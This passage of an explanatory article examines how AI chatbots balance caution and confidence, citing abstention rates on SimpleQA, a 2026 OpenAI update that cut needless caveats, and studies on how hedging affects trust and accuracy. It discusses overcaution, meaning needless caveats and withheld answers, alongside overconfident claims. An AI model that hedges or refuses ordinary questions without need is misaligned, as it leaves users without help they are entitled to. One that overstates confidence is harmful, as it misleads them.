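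The finding on reasoning training is less secure. GPT-5-mini withheld an answer on 63% of the SimpleQA questions and o4-mini on under 3%, though both are reasoning models. Reasoning training evidently doesn't always produce a model that answers everything, and the behavior the developer rewards during that training probably matters more.

None of the six groups in AbstentionBench is quite a near tie, either. A question about a dog's dose can't be settled without a missing fact, the dog's weight. In a near tie, the model may already have all the available evidence, which slightly favours one side. A model could learn to ask for the dog's weight and still declare a winner when one side leads by only 2 points.

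### Too confident or too cautious

Users complain about both excessive caveats and overly assertive answers. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's main models, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". It said the changes directly reflected user feedback.

The same model can easily be both too confident and too cautious. If a chatbot describes every polling lead as "A is ahead, but polls can be wrong," it is too confident about a 2-point lead and adds a needless warning to a 20-point one. Readers can't tell from the answer which kind of lead it describes. Removing the warning everywhere would please people who ask about the 20-point lead but mislead those who ask about the 2-point one.

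User feedback is a poor guide to which caveats to remove. People can tell immediately that a caveat is annoying, but they may never learn that a confident answer was wrong. Some complaints about hedging are fair, though, such as one from a patient who must choose a treatment tonight and gets a list of uncertainties but no recommendation.

Readers seem to tolerate stated uncertainty fairly well, especially when it is given as a number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Adding a numerical range to a figure only slightly reduced people's trust in the figure and its source, while saying in words that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. For a close poll, this favours "A's 2-point lead is inside the 6-point margin" over "it's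 hard to say".

Hedging can also help people make better decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less and agreed with it less often, but got more of the questions right, apparently because they copied fewer of its mistakes. The impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

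Some readers will ignore any warning. Kalai and colleagues suggest that for these readers, it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to give it with a statement of low confidence. Withholding would suit a case where the answer is a guess at a drug dose.
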